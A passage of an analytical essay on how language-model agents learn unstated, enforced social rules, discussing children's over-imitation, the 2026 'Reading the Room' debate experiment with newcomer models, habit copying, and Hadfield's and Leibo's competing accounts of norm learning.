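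Comparing required steps with optional ones helps show whether an agent is forgetting steps or treating the two kinds differently. Suppose an agent handling refunds drops the identity check in 10% of long conversations and a friendly question about the customer's day in 10% as well. It is probably forgetting things. If it drops the identity check in 1% and the friendly question in 60%, it is treating the two differently. A step's position also affects the results, so the optional step should come early in some conversations and late in others.

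Policy tests seldom allow this comparison because nearly everything in them is mandatory. Schabert and Peters's procedures, which used MUST, SHOULD and MAY, are closer to what a tester needs. Testers could easily add a few optional lines to the other tests, such as "you may mention the loyalty scheme", and make some of the customers impatient.

Even then, the policy would state which steps are binding. That suits a bank, which can write its rules down, but newcomers to a queue or an online forum have to work out the rules by watching other people.

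### Children and pointless steps

People who learn by watching often copy unnecessary steps. In a typical experiment, an adult takes a toy out of a box but also does something pointless, such as tapping the lid. Many children then tap the lid as well. Psychologists call this over-imitation and have two main explanations for it. The children may believe that tapping helps to open the box, or that they are supposed to tap the lid when opening it.

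Ben Kenward, Markus Karlsson and Joanna Persson argued for the second explanation in a paper published online in 2010. If they are right, over-imitation is a sensible guess by someone who doesn't yet know the rules. A child loses only a second by tapping the lid for no reason, but may get told off for ignoring a real rule.

The guess that a pointless step is a rule should become less attractive as the step's material cost rises. Stefanie Keupp and colleagues reported in 2016 that preschoolers take material costs into account and copy irrelevant actions selectively. Their copying is therefore some evidence that they can weigh a possible rule against the cost of following it. A program that copied every action regardless of cost would behave like the children when the cost was low, but not when it was high.

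### A debate with an unstated rule

Wynn, Satija and colleagues built a test of this kind for language models in *Reading the Room* (2026). Three models discuss difficult multiple-choice questions. Two, both GPT-5 Nano, are given a rule about how to write messages and always follow it. The newcomer, a small Google model called Gemma 3 4B, isn't given the rule. The other two share their answers and reasoning if the newcomer's latest message follows the rule. Otherwise, they reply only "No response."

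The newcomer has a reason to learn the rule, because seeing the others' reasoning improves its own answers. Over 50 questions, it mostly watches at first and then takes part more often. It can't tell from the silence which rule it has broken. This is realistic, because people often punish bad manners by ignoring the offender.

Wynn and colleagues used 48 rules, which they wanted to be so arbitrary that no model could have learned them in training:

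| Kind of rule | The rules |
|---|---|
| Include a symbol or emoji (17) | A smiley, arrow, tick, dagger, star, musical note, paragraph mark, section sign, plus-minus sign, approximately-equal sign, "because" sign or interrobang, or an emoji of a light bulb, tick, lightning bolt, star or target |
| Keep to a length (4) | Under 30 words, under 50 words, at least three paragraphs, or exactly three |
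| Use a word a certain number of times (8) | "Consider" or "side" at least once, "correct" or "result" at least twice, "AI" at least three times, "level" exactly once, "line" or "true" exactly twice |
| Use a stock phrase or opening (9) | Greet, say goodbye, restate the question, define something, add a personal reflection, number a step, begin with "Great question!", end with "(end)", or include "As an AI language model" |
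| Insert an invented word (6) | Begin with "gramblix" or "zorbax", end with "klomble", begin and end with "snondle", put "bibididi" in the first sentence, or use "frim" three times |
| Replace a word with an invented one (4) | "Drendal" for "and", "velmish" for "a", "prablix" for "answer", or "plok" for "therefore" |

Some of these aren't very novel. Plenty of text begins with a greeting, and chatbots have often written "Great question!" without anybody enforcing it, so the invented words are a cleaner test.

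When the newcomer simply had its last ten debates in its prompt, it hardly learned anything, and using Claude Sonnet didn't solve the problem. Wynn and colleagues therefore added what they call a normative module, a separate component that edits the newcomer's message before the others see it. They tried four designs:

- Direct Edit rewrites the message to resemble the others' messages, without ever stating a rule.
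- Infer + Edit first describes the rule in a sentence or two, then rewrites the message to fit.
- Contrastive compares the experienced models' messages with newcomer messages that the others ignored, and looks for what the ignored ones lacked.
- Theory of Mind estimates what each of the other models believes the rule to be and whether it is enforcing it.

The module can run on a stronger model than the newcomer. With Gemma 4 31B, messages followed the rule 68.5% of the time on average, compared with 35.8% for Qwen3 8B and 34.5% for GPT-5 Nano. Direct Edit was the best design overall, at 61.4%. Infer + Edit reached 63.3% with Gemma 4 31B but only 5.9% with Qwen3 8B, probably because a wrong description of the rule spoils every later message.

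The kind of rule mattered just as much. Rules that needed one small insertion, such as an emoji, averaged 60.8%, while rules about an exact number of words or paragraphs averaged 17.2%. A model that writes "true" three times instead of twice may have understood the rule and miscounted. Other differences are harder to explain. With Direct Edit, Qwen3 8B followed a rule to begin with the made-up word "gramblix" 62% of the time, but followed the same rule with another made-up word, "zorbax", only 1.6% of the time.

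Some of the Contrastive module's many scores of exactly zero may come from its instructions. Its prompt for rewriting messages specifies plain text with no special characters, yet 17 of the 48 rules require a symbol or emoji.

#### One rule among several habits

The next experiment comes closest to separating obligatory steps from optional ones. Wynn and colleagues gave the experienced models personal habits as well as the shared rule. For example, every model has to include a smiley, but one also writes in lower case and another uses exclamation marks. Nobody enforces the habits. A newcomer that understands this should use the smiley and ignore the habits.

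The newcomers copied both the rule and the habits. In general, combinations of module and model that followed the rule better also copied the habits more, and many combinations copied the habits more often than they followed the rule. The two modules designed to track enforcement, Contrastive and Theory of Mind, copied the habits somewhat less.

The written descriptions of the rule show what went wrong. In one debate, the only rule was to include a lightning bolt, but the Theory of Mind module's description required a lightning bolt, a star, the word "side" and the word "velmish" in every message, and gave them separate, made-up purposes. In another debate, the rule was to include a star, but the Contrastive module's description required "velmish" and left out the star.

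The finding that newcomers copied habits more often than they followed the rule sounds worse than it may be, because the count includes every message with at least one copied habit. Suppose there are three habits and a newcomer copies each of them independently in 30% of its messages. The share of messages with at least one is then:

1 − 0.7³ = 0.657

So this newcomer would score about 66% for copying. If it followed the real rule half the time, it would seem to prefer the habits, even though it followed each habit less often than the rule. Some apparent copying may also be coincidence, since a message about geometry could easily contain the word "side". Testing a newcomer that had never seen the habits would show how often that happens.

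Copying by Theory of Mind is also stronger evidence than copying by Direct Edit that the models can't tell a rule from a habit. Direct Edit's instructions are to make the message consistent with the patterns in the transcripts, and those patterns include a model's habits, so the module was following its instructions when it copied them. Theory of Mind's instructions are to look for something present in every message from the experienced models. A habit that only one of them has fails this test, so the module had both the instruction and the evidence it needed to rule the habit out.

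#### Two hundred words

Wynn and colleagues then added a drawback to copying, as Keupp and colleagues had done with children. They limited the newcomer's messages to 200 words and gave the experienced models ten long-winded habits. These included opening with a Shakespearean sonnet, writing an alliterative sentence for every letter of the alphabet, setting out a timeline with six dated entries, and numbering at least twelve steps of reasoning. The newcomer and its module both received the word limit. A newcomer that copied the sonnet could run out of words before answering the question or following the rule.

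The newcomer's accuracy and rule-following fell steeply with nearly every module and model. Both fell by more than half with Gemma 4 31B, which had been the best model. Wynn and colleagues conclude that the models had been imitating indiscriminately all along and couldn't stop when imitation hurt their performance.

That reading is plausible, but the drop could also occur because the long habits fill the transcripts the newcomer learns from. An emoji is harder to notice between a sonnet and a timeline than in a short paragraph, so a newcomer could do badly without copying any sonnets. Counting the sonnets the newcomer writes would settle this, as would testing the same long habits without a word limit.

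The comparison with children is also loose. No child took part in the debates, and a word limit isn't much like giving up something one wants. Children have had years of practice at noticing what annoys adults before they enter an experiment, whereas the newcomer had only 50 questions.

#### How far the result reaches

The newcomer has only four billion parameters, and most of the models running the modules are small too. Rule-following improved sharply with Gemma 4 31B, so the strongest models of late 2026 might do much better. But copying also increased, which gives some reason to doubt that a stronger model would automatically be more selective.

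All the rules concern the format of a message. A missing emoji harms nobody, and the only sign that it matters is the models' silence. By contrast, a newcomer buying groceries could work out that the shopkeeper needs the money without seeing anyone punished for not paying. The study is therefore relevant to obligations that exist because a group enforces them, such as queuing, but hardly relevant to moral ones.

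Each habit in the debates also belongs to an individual, unlike a customary step such as taking a basket, which most shoppers do. A newcomer could reject the habits just by noticing that not everybody has them, but using that shortcut in a supermarket would lead them to conclude wrongly that taking a basket is compulsory.

### Does an agent need a separate ability to detect rules?

Gillian Hadfield, one of the researchers behind *Reading the Room*, has argued for years that artificial agents need what she calls normative competence, the ability to work out which rules a group actually enforces. The paper's argument is that social rules are numerous, differ between groups and can change within a single conversation, and that members seldom state them in full. Training a model on approved behaviour fixes its targets in advance, so the training can't cover groups that form later. The model has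 to learn the rules instead from seeing who gets ignored or excluded.

Arbitrary rules also serve a purpose under this argument. In 2018, Hadfield, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and McKane Andrus examined what they called silly rules, which have no direct effect on anyone's welfare. Such rules come up often and take little effort to follow, so they give people frequent chances to see whether others in the group still enforce rules. If everyone at a club frowns at a guest without a tie, a member has some reason to expect that they would also object to a guest who steals. An agent that dismissed the tie as mere custom would break a rule that members enforce and would also miss this evidence about whether they enforce other rules.

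Joel Leibo and colleagues give a more general explanation in their theory of appropriateness, which treats moral language as one way of talking about norms. They argue that people mostly act by completing a pattern, as if asking what someone like them would do in such a situation, and that punishment and approval shape these patterns. The theory covers morality and manners without separate mechanisms, and it suits language models, which also work by continuing patterns. A 2026 version extends it to norms of rationality.

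The two sides agree about a good deal. Wynn and colleagues, for example, cite Leibo's work alongside Hadfield's to support the claim that arbitrary rules help keep a system of norms stable. The two sides disagree about whether an agent that is good enough at continuing patterns will thereby learn which parts of a pattern are compulsory.

*Reading the Room* partly supports each account. Direct Edit never stated a rule, yet it followed the rules better than the modules that reasoned about them, which favours pattern completion as a way of complying. But it was instructed to copy whatever the others did, and its success involved that copying, which doesn't help an agent that has to save time. A supporter of Leibo's account could answer that silence is also part of the pattern, and that a larger model with more experience of being ignored would learn to leave the habits out. The experiment doesn't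 rule this out.

A better test would give both experienced models the same unenforced habit. Suppose both always begin with "Great question!" and include a light bulb, but refuse to answer only when the light bulb is missing from a message. Because both elements are equally common, the newcomer has to leave each one out once and see whether the others still reply. The tester could also add an enforced rule that seldom applies, such as apologising after correcting a mistake. Then, as in a crossed test, the newcomer couldn't tell whether a behaviour is required from how common it is.

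On Hadfield's view, a model without a component for detecting enforcement should keep writing "Great question!" indefinitely. If a strong general model dropped the phrase within a few rounds and kept the light bulb, the case for a separate component would be much weaker.
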